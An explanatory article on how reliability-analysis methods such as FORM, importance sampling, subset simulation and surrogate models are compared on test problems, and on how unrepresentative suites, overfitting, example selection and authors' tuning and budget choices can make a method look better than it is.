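# Benchmark overfitting and unrepresentative test problems in comparisons of reliability methods

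## How are reliability methods compared?

Engineers use reliability analysis to estimate how likely a bridge, an aircraft component or some other system is to fail, given that its loads, materials and dimensions are uncertain. Well-designed systems fail rarely, sometimes with a probability below one in a million, so engineers cannot wait for enough real failures to count. Instead, they build a computer model of the system and estimate how often random inputs would make the model fail. Reliability methods are the algorithms for doing this. Researchers keep proposing new ones, usually supported by their performance on a short list of test problems. A similar estimation problem has recently come up for language models, where the rare event is an output that a model almost never produces.

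Reliability analysis represents the computer model as a limit-state function g, which takes a vector u of random inputs and returns a number. The system fails when g(u) ≤ 0, though some authors use the opposite sign convention. The failure probability p is the probability that g(u) ≤ 0, which is an integral over the region of inputs where the system fails. *Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) points out that the analyst knows this region only implicitly. To find out whether a given u belongs to it, the analyst has to run the model. A single run may be a long finite-element computation, so researchers measure a method's computational effort by the number of times it evaluates g. Most methods first transform the inputs into independent standard normal variables, whose joint density is highest at the origin and falls off equally in every direction.

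Scoring an estimate requires a reference probability. For a few problems, the exact value is available. In an example from *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), failure means that two normal inputs add up to more than 9. The failure boundary is a straight line, so the normal distribution function gives the probability directly, about 10⁻¹⁰. Most problems have no such formula, so the reference comes from a much larger computation than the methods being tested are allowed to use.

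### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

The obvious method is Monte Carlo simulation: draw N inputs at random, evaluate g at each, and report the fraction that fail. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, derive its relative standard error, meaning the standard deviation of the estimate divided by its mean:

δ = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) for small p.

Solving for N gives N ≈ 1/(pδ²), so a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/p evaluations, enough to produce about a hundred failures. At p = 10⁻⁶, that is 10⁸ evaluations, or 190 years of computing if each evaluation lasts one minute.

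An advantage of Monte Carlo is that its error depends only on N and p, not on the number of inputs or the shape of the failure region. Faster methods give up some of this generality. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) describes the trade-off: a method that assumes more about the problem typically needs less computation, but it applies less widely. The result of a comparison therefore depends heavily on which methods' assumptions the test problems satisfy.

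### Four families of methods

The first-order reliability method (FORM) searches for the design point, which is the point of the failure region nearest the origin, and replaces the failure boundary with a plane through it. If the design point lies at distance β, called the reliability index, the estimated failure probability is Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. FORM assumes that the boundary is nearly flat around a single dominant design point. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) notes that the search also assumes that g decreases on the way to that point. A parabolic boundary in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) has two design points, at distances of about 2.91 and 3.09. With a plane at each, FORM gives 2.82·10⁻³, compared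 with a reference of 3.02·10⁻³ from 10⁸ Monte Carlo samples. An analyst who found only the nearer point would report about 1.8·10⁻³.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which failure is common, and weights each failing sample by the ratio of its original density to its new density to correct for the oversampling. The ideal choice would be the original distribution restricted to the failure region, but writing that down requires knowing p itself. In practice, the method relies on the analyst or a preliminary search finding the whole region where g ≤ 0. Beck and Zuev illustrate this with a ten-input problem whose failure region consists of two separate, roughly symmetric halves. A sampling distribution centred on both halves gave a mean estimate of 3.4·10⁻³, the same as Monte Carlo, with a relative spread of 8.3% over 100 runs. A distribution centred on one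 half gave a wrong mean estimate of 1.8·10⁻³, but with a smaller spread of 5.5%.

Subset simulation writes the small probability as a product of larger conditional ones. It lowers a threshold on g in stages, choosing each threshold so that about a tenth of the current samples fall below it. Random walks confined below the threshold then produce new samples for the next stage. A probability of 10⁻⁶ becomes six factors of 0.1. Beck and Zuev estimate that the method is roughly 800 times more efficient than Monte Carlo at that probability.

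Subset simulation implicitly requires that low values of g near the origin lead towards the part of the failure region that contains most of the failure probability. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructed a two-input system that violates this requirement. The system fails if u₁ ≥ 4 or u₂ ≥ 5, so nearly all of its failure probability, about 3.2·10⁻⁵, lies on the u₁ side. But near the origin, Breitung's g falls steeply with u₂ and only slowly with u₁, so the samples tend to move towards the u₂ side. A run that loses the u₁ side can find only the remaining 2.9·10⁻⁷, which is too low by a factor of about a hundred, or two decades (a decade is a factor of ten). If g were instead the smaller of 4 − u₁ and 5 − u₂, the same inputs would fail, but this problem would not arise. The performance of subset simulation therefore depends on the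 values of g well inside the safe region, which do not affect p.

Active learning with a surrogate tries to avoid most evaluations of g altogether. The surrogate is a cheap approximation of g, most often a Gaussian process regression, which also supplies an estimate of its own error at every point. Moustapha and colleagues describe the loop that nearly all such methods share:

1. Evaluate g at a small initial set of inputs, typically some tens, and fit the surrogate.
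2. Estimate the failure probability on the surrogate, where samples cost almost nothing.
3. Stop if the estimate has settled.
4. Otherwise evaluate g where a new value would be most informative, often where the surrogate is least sure of the sign of g, and refit.

Only the sign of g matters for p, so the method can concentrate its evaluations near the boundary and ignore the rest. This relies on g being regular enough to predict its sign elsewhere from a few evaluations. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) lists the amount of training data needed for complicated failure surfaces in high dimension as a weakness of surrogates. When g is regular enough, the method needs far fewer evaluations than simulation without a surrogate. For ten inputs, Moustapha and colleagues allowed at most 220 evaluations, whereas they say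 advanced simulation without a surrogate usually needs thousands to tens of thousands.

### What a typical comparison reports

An author with a new method usually takes a few limit-state functions from earlier papers as the test suite. Because most of the methods involve random sampling, the author runs each one many times on each problem and reports the number of evaluations of g, the error against the reference probability, and the spread of the estimates across runs. Kinnear and DiazDelaO, for instance, ran their method and two competitors 100 times on every function. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) plots relative error against the average number of evaluations over 20 runs, on problems that include a function with four failure branches and one whose boundary is a hypersphere.

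The comparison by Moustapha and colleagues is much larger. They combined surrogates, sampling algorithms and stopping rules into 39 strategies and ran these on 20 problems, with 15 repetitions for nearly all of them. The problems had between 2 and 100 inputs and failure probabilities from 3·10⁻² to about 10⁻⁷.

Each reported quantity is of little use without the others. Judged only by its spread, the one-sided importance sampler above would look excellent. The mean can also mislead. Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran sequential importance sampling, a close relative of subset simulation, 100 times on Breitung's two-input system. The estimates fell into two clusters, depending on whether the run had reached the design point. Their average may be acceptable, but an engineer whose model is slow to run will probably run the method only once, and that run may miss the design point.

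Comparisons also depend on whether error is measured in the reliability index β or in the failure probability. Moustapha and colleagues measured it in β, and when they ranked strategies by number of evaluations, they accepted any result within 5% of the reference. Underestimating β by 5% raises the probability by less than a quarter for their most likely failure (β near 1.86), but almost fourfold for their rarest (β near 5.15).

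The reference values are also open to question. Moustapha and colleagues used Monte Carlo for most problems, with samples large enough for a relative standard error of 1%. For the four rarest failures, they used enlarged samples with subset simulation, which was also one of the three sampling algorithms being compared. If subset simulation missed part of a failure region, a method that found that part would be penalized for a correct result. The large samples make this less likely but don't rule it out.

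### Three faults that look alike

Moustapha and colleagues surveyed the field and judged that published methods, whatever their claimed advantages, work best under certain conditions and do not consistently outperform others across the whole range of reliability problems. We can't tell from this alone what went wrong in the original comparisons, because at least three different faults would produce the same result. People tend to group these faults together as overfitting or cherry-picking.

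**Unrepresentative suite.** The problems in the suite differ systematically from those to which the author, or the reader, applies the conclusions. Suppose a suite contains only straight and gently curved boundaries. FORM is exact on the straight ones and close on the others, and the suite's verdict in its favour is honest: FORM had no settings to tune, and the author reported every problem. Now take the boundary in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022), a sine wave laid over a sloping line. The FORM plane touches the crest of one wave and counts everything beyond it as failure, including the safe gaps between crests. The estimate is 6.29·10⁻⁶ and the correct value 1.217·10⁻⁶, an error of about 0.7 decades. The remedy is a different choice of problems, which first requires someone to say what kinds of problem the conclusions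 are meant for. Testing FORM on fresh problems with flat boundaries would only confirm the mistake. (How far the usual test functions fall short in this respect is a matter on which critics have published a good deal.)

**Suite overfitting** occurs when a method improves on the suite's own problems but not on new problems of the same kind. Another function from Breitung, g = 15 − |u₁u₂|, has four design points at equal distances from the origin. Subset simulation found all four in only nine of 50 runs. Suppose the problems of interest are copies of this function rotated through random angles. Rotation does not affect p, since the input density is the same in every direction. The suite consists of three random copies, so it is small but not biased. By trial and error, a developer arrives at an importance sampler with narrow clusters at exactly the twelve design points of these copies. It performs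 very well on the suite, but on a fourth copy, whose design points fall between the clusters, it will tend to miss most of the failure region.

Designing and tuning the method on one set of problems and scoring it on another would have exposed the fault, even though the choice of problems was sound and the developer concealed nothing. Kinnear and DiazDelaO took a partial precaution by fixing their method's tuning parameters to avoid fitting it to each problem separately. This is worthwhile, but common settings can still fit a suite as a whole. For example, their formula for the sampling budget treats every problem as having at least 25 inputs, because they found by experiment that it otherwise gave too few samples in low dimensions. How well such a constant works beyond the suite can be tested only on new problems.

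**Example selection** occurs when an author decides which problems to report after seeing, or being able to guess, how the methods do on them. For example, two equally good methods might each win by chance on ten of twenty problems. If one method's author reports only five of its wins, the table shows that method winning every time, even though nobody has tuned anything and the five problems may resemble the other fifteen in dimension, shape and rarity. The author can prevent this by settling the list of problems before anyone can foresee the results, and then reporting the results for every problem. Holding back test problems does not help if the author can still choose which test results to report.

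Researchers can select test problems openly. Kinnear and DiazDelaO say that all but the last of their functions have the kind of shape that often defeats the methods they compare against. Testing on such functions is a sensible way to show that a known weakness exists and that a new method repairs it, but it cannot show how often engineers will meet such shapes. Selecting problems for their difficulty also makes the list unrepresentative of ordinary problems. If a neutral party who knew nothing about the methods had drawn up the same list, it would not be a case of example selection, but the list would still contain mostly difficult shapes.

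## What do the usual test problems leave out?

Most of the usual test problems have only two inputs. UQTestFuns' *Test Functions for Reliability Analysis*, part of the documentation of a Python library, lists functions that researchers typically use to compare reliability methods. In July 2026 the list had eleven entries, of which eight had two inputs and the other three had five, six and eight. Six of the eleven come from work published between 1990 and 2004. Some are short engineering formulas, such as those for a cantilever beam, a cracked pipe and the shaft of a speed reducer. Others do little more than define a shape in the plane.

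The UQTestFuns list shows which functions are easily available to authors, but not how often they use each one. An author who picks only from this list will test a method on at most eight inputs. Other collections include problems with more. *Reliability analysis examples* (Engineering Risk Analysis Group, 2018) contains six common benchmarks, three of which work with any number of inputs, and the suite of Moustapha and colleagues went up to 100 inputs.

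Testing only on problems with few inputs can hide a serious limitation. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* presents a method that divides the input space into simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts). The work of tracking them grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the paper acknowledges that the method is practical only up to eight. The method could therefore run on every function in the UQTestFuns list, and tests on those functions alone would have given readers no reason to suspect a limit.

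### The four-branch function

One entry on the list, the four-branch function, turns up again and again. Here g(u) is the smallest of four expressions:

- 3 + 0.1(u₁ − u₂)² − (u₁ + u₂)/√2
- 3 + 0.1(u₁ − u₂)² + (u₁ + u₂)/√2
- u₁ − u₂ + 7/√2
- u₂ − u₁ + 7/√2

Each expression stands for one component, and the system fails if any component does. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the geometry easier to see. With v = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and w = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, the system fails if |v| ≥ 3 + 0.2w² or |w| ≥ 3.5. The safe region is a square with two opposite sides that curve inwards. At their closest points, the two curved branches are 3 from the origin and the two flat ones are 3.5 from it. The Engineering Risk Analysis Group gives a reference failure probability of 2.26·10⁻³, from a million Monte Carlo samples.

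The function is a reasonable test of whether a method detects that there are several ways to fail, but missing some of them causes only a small error. Each flat branch contributes Φ(−3.5), or about 2.3·10⁻⁴, to the failure probability, which leaves about 9·10⁻⁴ for each curved one. A method that found only one curved branch would be too low by a factor of 2.5, or 0.4 decades, and one that found only a flat branch would be too low by one decade. The failure is also not very rare, since plain Monte Carlo needs only about 44,000 evaluations for a relative standard error of 10%.

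*An energy-based model approach to rare event probability estimation* (Friedli, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2023) describes the four-branch function as a common benchmark and uses it as one of three test cases, with a soil contamination problem and a simple load-and-capacity example. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) also presents it as a classical test case, but changes the constant 7 to 6 and defines failure as g falling below −4 instead of 0, which lowers the failure probability to 5.6·10⁻⁹.

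These changes make failure rarer, but they also simplify the problem. With the new threshold, the flat branches lie at distance 3 + 4/√2, or 5.83, and the curved ones at distance 7. The two flat branches contribute 2Φ(−5.83), or 5.6·10⁻⁹, to the failure probability, and the curved branches add less than a thousandth of that. So the harder version of the four-branch function is effectively a problem with two parallel straight boundaries, which FORM with a plane at each of the two nearest points would solve almost exactly. On the standard version, FORM with a plane at each of the four branches gives about 3.2·10⁻³, which is 40% too high. Two papers that report results on "the four-branch function" may therefore have tested quite different problems.

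A recent paper illustrates how authors build a suite out of such material. Kinnear and DiazDelaO used five problems in 2026:

- Breitung's piecewise linear function (two inputs), which the previous section described.
- The "meatball" function (two inputs), also from Breitung, whose failure region has four parts.
- A pair of masses on springs (two inputs, the spring stiffnesses), which fails if the first mass moves too far within 20 seconds.
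- A vehicle suspension (three inputs).
- A portfolio of loans (32, 102 or 252 inputs), which fails if too many borrowers default.

They also ran versions of the first four problems with about 100 and with 300 inputs, and how they constructed these versions matters a good deal.

### What changes with more inputs

Suppose a system with d inputs fails when |u| > 5, so the safe region is a ball around the origin. Every point on the ball's surface is a design point, and FORM returns Φ(−5), or 2.9·10⁻⁷, for any d. The true failure probability is the probability that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom exceeds 25.

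| Inputs | FORM | True probability | FORM too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9·10⁻⁷ | 3.7·10⁻⁶ | 13 |
| 10 | 2.9·10⁻⁷ | 5.3·10⁻³ | about 18,600 |
| 25 | 2.9·10⁻⁷ | 0.46 | about 1.6 million |

FORM's error grows from 1.1 orders of magnitude with two inputs to 4.3 with ten. With 25 inputs, the system fails almost half the time, but FORM estimates a failure probability below one in a million.

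The probability density is highest at the origin, but there is very little volume near it. With d input variables, the volume at distance r grows as rᵈ⁻¹, while the density falls as exp(−r²/2). Their product peaks at √(d − 1), so in high dimension nearly all random samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √d. Reliability researchers call this shell the important ring. With 100 input variables, its radius is about 10, so a typical sample lies far outside a sphere of radius 5 around the origin.

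FORM also underestimates the failure probability when the sphere is enlarged as inputs are added to keep the true value at 10⁻⁶, which is more realistic than a system that fails half the time. With two inputs, the radius is 5.26 and FORM is too low by a factor of about 14. With 100 inputs, the radius is about 13.5 and FORM gives roughly 10⁻⁴¹.

The Engineering Risk Analysis Group recommends a function whose failure boundary is a plane rather than a sphere, g(u) = β − (u₁ + … + u_d)/√d, for studying how methods behave as the number of inputs, d, changes. For every d, its failure probability is Φ(−β) and FORM is exact. An author who tested FORM on this family with up to 1,000 inputs would correctly report no loss of accuracy, and a reader could easily conclude that FORM copes well with high dimension.

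A sphere is an extreme case because it bends towards the origin in every direction, but much gentler curvature has a similar effect. For example, if a system fails when u₁ ≥ 5 − 0.01(u₂² + … + u_d²), there is a single design point, at distance 5, and the boundary is almost flat around it. With two inputs, FORM's estimate is about 6% too low, which doesn't indicate how large the error becomes with more inputs. With 100 inputs, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 125, because the sum of squares is typically near 99 and brings the boundary about one unit closer to the origin.

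It is harder to say how often real boundaries behave like this. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* argues that FORM may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems but cannot reveal how accurate its answer is. If that is right, a good record on planar boundaries gives an engineer little reason to trust FORM on an unfamiliar model with a hundred inputs.

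Importance sampling has its own difficulty with dimension, which appears even when the boundary is a plane. Suppose the sampling distribution is a normal distribution centred on the design point, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in every direction instead of 1. Each direction parallel to the boundary then multiplies the mean squared weight, and with it the number of samples needed, by 1.44/√1.88, or about 1.05. With two inputs there is one such direction, so about 5% more samples are needed. With 100 inputs there are 99 such directions, and the combined factor is about 130. With 300 inputs it is about 2.3 million. A standard deviation of exactly 1 keeps the factor at 1 for any number of inputs, but a developer working with only two could choose 1.2 as a sensible precaution and not notice the harm. Au and Beck, in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* (2003), investigated when importance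 sampling stays usable for normal inputs. They were interested in structures with many uncertain parameters and in dynamic problems, where failure means that a vibrating structure exceeds some limit for the first time.

More inputs also make a surrogate harder to build, because it has to be fitted to g from a limited number of evaluations. A general quadratic function has 6 coefficients with two inputs, 66 with ten and 5,151 with 100. Searching the surrogate gets harder as well. *An efficient surrogate-aided importance sampling framework for reliability analysis* (2020) considers inputs between −5 and 5 and calls for one candidate point per unit of volume. With d inputs that takes 10ᵈ points, which is 100 for two inputs and ten billion for ten. Ten billion evaluations take too much computation even for a surrogate, and for large d the paper suggests searching for design points instead.

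### The critics of low-dimensional testing

Researchers have written about these difficulties for over twenty years. Schueller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004), in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, reviewed approximate and simulation methods and concluded that procedures that perform well in low dimensions may become impractical as the dimension increases considerably. They also observed that some types of Monte Carlo simulation can handle high-dimensional problems. Results on low-dimensional problems therefore cannot show which methods will keep working as the dimension increases.

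In *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008) used the geometry of the normal distribution to explain many of these results. They argued that importance sampling generally fails in high dimensions, and that choosing a suitable fixed sampling distribution is practically impossible for general nonlinear problems. They also questioned how much the design point matters in strongly nonlinear problems.

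A plane at distance 5 from the origin, with 100 inputs, helps to explain that last doubt. Among the inputs that fail, the 99 coordinates parallel to the plane are still standard normal, so a typical failing input lies about 10 units from the design point, and almost none lie near it. FORM is exact here only because the boundary stays flat as far out as the failures, and evaluating g close to the design point cannot confirm that it does.

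Katafygiotis and Zuev applied the same reasoning to the random walks inside subset simulation. The standard random walk changes all inputs together and accepts or rejects the whole move. They say that this does not work in high dimensions, and that a modified version, which accepts or rejects the change to each input separately, solves the problem. The choice of random walk matters much less with two inputs, so tests on two-input problems might well have failed to reveal one of the more important improvements in the field.

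The field did respond to the critique. *Benchmark Study on Reliability Estimation in Higher Dimensions of Structural Systems* describes a joint comparison, proposed in 2004, on three problems with large numbers of random variables. The organisers included linear and nonlinear systems and aimed to cover a wide range of cases of practical interest. The critique is not obscure, since *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) has 482 citations in Scopus. Two-input functions have nevertheless remained in use, probably because they are convenient.

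### High dimension in name only

Authors who want a high-dimensional test often stretch a small one. Kinnear and DiazDelaO turned two-input functions into 100-input functions by giving each original input a group of 50 new ones. The function receives

z₁ = (x₁ + … + x₅₀)/√50 and z₂ = (x₅₁ + … + x₁₀₀)/√50

in place of u₁ and u₂. If the x's are independent standard normal variables, so are z₁ and z₂, and the failure probability does not change. The scalable plane of the Engineering Risk Analysis Group has the same form: it is the one-input function β − z, stretched to d inputs.

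A stretched problem has 100 inputs, but only two directions matter. The design points stay at the same distances, and the boundary is perfectly flat in the other 98 directions. FORM therefore makes exactly the same error with 100 or 300 inputs as it did with two, so this kind of test cannot reproduce what happens with the sphere. The stretched problems also differ somewhat from the ones Kinnear and DiazDelaO say they want to solve. They assume that g is sensitive to all its inputs, which they say rules out dimension reduction, but anyone who identified z₁ and z₂ could reduce the stretched problems to two inputs. They describe stretching as a controlled way of studying algorithms, not a physical model, and say that application examples complement it. Of their three application examples, only the loan portfolio has many inputs of its own.

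Even so, the stretched problems were very informative. Improved cross entropy, one of the competing methods, fits an importance sampling distribution in stages. The table shows its mean estimate over 100 runs.

| Problem | Reference probability | Mean, 2 or 3 inputs | Mean, 99 or 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | 3.18·10⁻⁵ | 2.92·10⁻⁵ | 2.73·10⁻⁷ |
| Meatball | 1.12·10⁻⁵ | 1.10·10⁻⁵ | 1.66·10⁻⁶ |
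| Masses on springs | 2.48·10⁻⁵ | 1.87·10⁻⁵ | 7.94·10⁻⁶ |
| Vehicle suspension | 1.32·10⁻⁶ | 1.32·10⁻⁶ | 1.25·10⁻⁸ |

In the small versions, the method is within 25% of the reference every time. In the larger versions, it is too low by a factor of about 100 on two of the four problems, which a comparison that stopped at three inputs would have missed. The meatball figure also makes the method look more reliable than it is. The relative spread there was 9.95, about the largest value that 100 runs can produce, so a single run must have supplied nearly the whole mean while the other 99 found next to nothing. Kinnear and DiazDelaO kept the sample size at 2,000 per stage in every dimension, and more samples might have improved some of these runs.

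Stretching a problem to more inputs can also make it easier. Sequential importance sampling gave a mean estimate of 8.01·10⁻⁶ on the two-input meatball function and 1.13·10⁻⁵ on the 300-input version, where the mean was very close to the reference. Kinnear and DiazDelaO suspect that the construction changes how the random walks move. Individual runs remained very unreliable, with a relative spread of 3.5.

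The loan portfolio shows that a large number of inputs and a rough g do not by themselves make a problem hard. It has up to 252 inputs of its own, and its g counts defaults, so g changes in whole steps and has no useful slope. Even so, all three methods had acceptable means, and with 32 and 102 inputs all three had a relative spread below a quarter. The shape of the failure region and the route to it matter at least as much as the number of inputs and the roughness of g.

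### When falling levels lead the wrong way

Most standard functions have another convenient feature: g falls fairly steadily from the origin towards the failure region. Subset simulation depends on this, and the previous section described a function of Breitung's that takes advantage of it. Breitung, in *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, constructs another example, which shows the mechanism more clearly because both of its components are perfectly ordinary. With v and w as before, they are

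g₁ = 0.6 + 0.05w² − 0.1v and g₂ = 5 + v,

and g is the smaller of the two. The first component fails beyond a curved boundary at v = 6, and the second fails beyond a plane at v = −5. (The paper prints different coordinates for the design points, but these distances follow from its formulas.) The plane is closer to the origin, so it holds nearly all of the failure probability: Φ(−5), or 2.9·10⁻⁷, compared with about 3.7·10⁻¹⁰ on the curved side.

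The regions below the intermediate levels of g are arranged quite differently.

| Level of g | Distance to the curved side | Distance to the plane side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 0 (failure) | 6.0 | 5.0 |

At level 0.4 the curved side is much nearer, and only about one in 6,000 of the inputs below that level lies on the plane side. Breitung used 500 samples per level, so there will usually be none on that side. At level 0.2 about 5% of the samples, or 25 out of 500, should be on the plane side. But new samples come from random walks that start at the old ones, and a walk would have to jump almost nine units across the safe region to get there. At a level of about 0.11 the two sides are equally far away, and below that the plane side is nearer, but by then the algorithm has no samples on it. Breitung's run ended on the curved side, where the best possible estimate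 is too low by a factor of nearly 800, or 2.9 decades.

The user would see no sign of this error in the output. The estimates on the curved side can agree well from run to run, and the same algorithm gives the right answer when g₁ is the whole problem. Multiplying g₁ by ten would move neither failure boundary, but it would make both components fall at the same rate, and the plane side would then be nearer at every level from 0.4 down. An engineer who combines a stress in one unit with a displacement in another could create or remove this difficulty without noticing.

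Breitung argues that the basic logic of subset simulation is wrong because it treats the nearest point at one level as a guide to the nearest point at the next, when that point can jump. He writes that the method produces wrong results for anything without "simple-Simon geometry", even with two inputs, and that it systematically underestimates failure probabilities. He says this went unnoticed because the field's problems changed. Forty years earlier they had a few variables and smooth limit-state functions, whereas g is now often the output of a large finite-element program that nobody can picture. In his 2017 paper, Breitung complains that many papers on subset simulation use similar, simple examples, and that most of the literature tries to make the method more efficient instead of finding out when it works.

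His examples show that the failure is real, but the word "systematically" needs qualifying. He accepts that the method will find the right answer with enough samples and runs, but objects that users cannot tell how many are enough. Kinnear and DiazDelaO's results for sequential importance sampling on the piecewise linear function fit this milder claim. Some runs missed the design point, but the mean estimate over all 100 runs was 4.16·10⁻⁵, somewhat above the reference of 3.18·10⁻⁵.

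Breitung also seems to disagree with Katafygiotis and Zuev about the design point. Breitung holds that a correct method has to find every point of the failure region that is nearest the origin, while Katafygiotis and Zuev doubt that such points matter much in strongly nonlinear, high-dimensional problems. However, they are considering different extremes. Breitung's theory describes failure becoming rarer while the number of inputs stays the same, and the probability then gathers around the nearest points. With many inputs and a fixed failure probability, it spreads out over the important ring. Breitung concedes that FORM becomes less efficient as the dimension grows and will need help from dimension reduction. The four-branch function has two inputs and a failure probability of 2·10⁻³, which makes it an easy case from either point of view.

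### Which methods the omissions favour

A suite whose problems each have a single design point favours local methods. FORM and importance sampling around the design point need only one search, which starts near the origin and heads downhill. When there are no other failure regions to find, a method that keeps looking for them wastes evaluations. Kinnear and DiazDelaO acknowledge this about their own method, which deliberately searches for several regions. Their loan portfolio problem has a single important region, and it is their only problem whose geometry does not tend to mislead the competing methods. With 102 inputs, improved cross entropy had a relative spread of 6% there and used 8,200 evaluations, while their own method had a spread of 12% and used 14,300. But improved cross entropy went badly wrong on the stretched problems. Anyone choosing between the two methods using only problems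 like the portfolio would therefore have picked the one that fails on the others.

Breitung quotes the reliability researcher Rüdiger Rackwitz as saying that multiple design points are more frequent "than one might wish", and that the hardest part is usually knowing whether a problem has them. Nobody seems to have counted how often they occur.

A smooth g favours surrogates for a similar reason. Each branch of the four-branch function is either linear or quadratic, so six well-placed evaluations determine any one of them completely. A Gaussian process also assumes that nearby inputs give similar outputs, which is a safe assumption nearly everywhere on such a function. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* treats a different kind of problem, in which a computer model outputs only whether the system survived. An evaluation deep in the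 safe region then gives no information about how far away failure is. FORM has no slope to follow, subset simulation has no intermediate levels, and a surrogate has to locate the boundary from yes-or-no results alone.

Surrogates can still work on awkward functions. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) tests a method that fits separate surrogates in different parts of the input space on Breitung's piecewise linear function. Most runs at first underestimated the failure probability, as Breitung designed the function to make them do, but the method kept dividing the space and refitting, and the median run met its stopping criterion after 400 evaluations. The function has only two inputs, which made the space easier to explore. The same exploration would take far more evaluations with 100 inputs that all matter.

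### What simple functions are good for

Researchers have good reasons to keep using these functions. A formula takes almost no time to evaluate, so researchers can easily estimate a reference probability from 10⁸ Monte Carlo samples, and sometimes they can calculate it exactly. With two inputs, they can plot every sample and see where a run went wrong, which is how Breitung explains his examples. Kinnear and DiazDelaO defend their stylised functions by saying that they "isolate geometric features" known to cause trouble. In a finite-element model with 200 inputs, a wrong answer could have many causes, and finding the right one might take months.

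Only some of these advantages require two inputs. The Engineering Risk Analysis Group's test problems include one in which failure occurs when the sum of d exponential variables exceeds a threshold. The gamma distribution gives the exact failure probability for any d, and the boundary becomes strongly curved once the inputs are transformed to normal variables. The group's sphere problem also works for any d, and has an extra parameter that changes the slope of g without moving the failure boundary. If a method's accuracy changes with that parameter, the change must come from the values of g away from the boundary. An author can therefore vary the dimension or the slope one at a time and still know the exact failure probability.

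Exact answers need checking as well. The group's printed formula for the sphere has r²/d instead of r²/2. The two agree for two inputs (d = 2), the case the group works out and plots, so the error doesn't show there. For ten inputs and a radius of 5, the printed formula gives 0.89 instead of 0.0053, so anyone who used it as the reference would judge correct methods to be wrong by a factor of more than 100.

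Simple functions are well suited to finding programming errors, explaining why a method fails, and refuting a claim that it works in general. One clear counterexample refutes such a claim, even if it is artificial, so Breitung doesn't need to show that engineers often meet functions like his. But he remarks that it is practically impossible to prove a method correct with examples, and a few successes on two-input problems are particularly weak support for a claim about large engineering models. They also can't justify recommending one method over another for general use, because the recommendation would depend on how many problems with one design point, and how many with several, the researcher chose to include.

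Breitung's counterexamples have since become standard test problems. Two of the five functions in Kinnear and DiazDelaO's suite are his, and the 2021 surrogate paper used one of these. This is an improvement on suites in which every path from the origin leads to the right failure region. But anyone developing a method today can read how subset simulation fails on these functions and make sure that the new method passes.

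## How can an author's choices make a method look better than it is?

Besides having the advantage of knowing the standard test problems, a method's developer usually chooses which problems to use, which competitors to include, how carefully to tune each method, how many evaluations of g to allow, when to stop a run, how to measure error, and how many times to repeat each run. Most of these choices have more than one defensible option, so an author who tends to pick the one that favors the new method can produce a misleading table without doing anything a colleague would object to.

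### The decisions an author makes

Authors naturally test a method on the kind of problem they know, which is often the kind that gave them the idea for it. They also leave out some problems, perhaps because the reference probability took too long to compute or the new method didn't converge. Leaving out a problem for non-convergence may remove the one on which the method did worst, even though the omission seems routine.

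The choice of competing methods can matter just as much. Suppose a new method needs 100,000 evaluations to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative standard error of 10%. Plain Monte Carlo needs 10⁸, so a table of only these two methods shows a thousandfold saving. By Beck and Zuev's estimate, subset simulation would need about 125,000 evaluations, so the saving over it would be a fifth. The author may have left subset simulation out just because they had no working code for it.

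Tuning is harder for readers to detect. In *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) describe how authors tend to accept a poor result from a competing method but, when their own method gives one, look for the programming error until they find it. Authors may also give a competing method unsuitable settings because they don't know it well. For example, the slightly widened sampling distribution described earlier does importance sampling little harm with two inputs but a great deal with 100. An author who takes this setting from a paper on two-input problems and uses it in a 100-input comparison is following a published recommendation, but it will make importance sampling perform much worse than it would with suitable settings.

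When methods improve at different rates, which one wins depends on the evaluation budget. Suppose a surrogate's relative error levels off at 20%, while a sampling method has a relative error of 10/√N after N evaluations. The surrogate is more accurate only for budgets below 2,500 evaluations. An author who works with slow finite-element models can justify a budget of 400, and one who works with fast models can justify 10,000.

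If each method runs until it stops by itself, the comparison depends on the stopping rules. Asking plain Monte Carlo for a relative standard error of 5% instead of 10% quadruples the number of evaluations without changing the method. Similarly, a cautious stopping rule in active learning keeps evaluating g after the estimate has settled. An author might instead report how many evaluations the new method took to come within 5% of the reference probability, but a user couldn't stop at that point because they don't have the reference.

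An author also chooses the error measure, and switching from relative error to error in decades can reverse a ranking. Even an author who has computed both must decide which one to put in the main table.

Too few repeats can hide an occasional bad result. A method that misses the main part of the failure region in one run out of ten has a 35% chance of completing ten repeats without a miss, but only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of completing 100. An author who sees a bad run in the first ten may also suspect a bug, change something and start again, while ten good runs, even if they were lucky, give no reason to look further.

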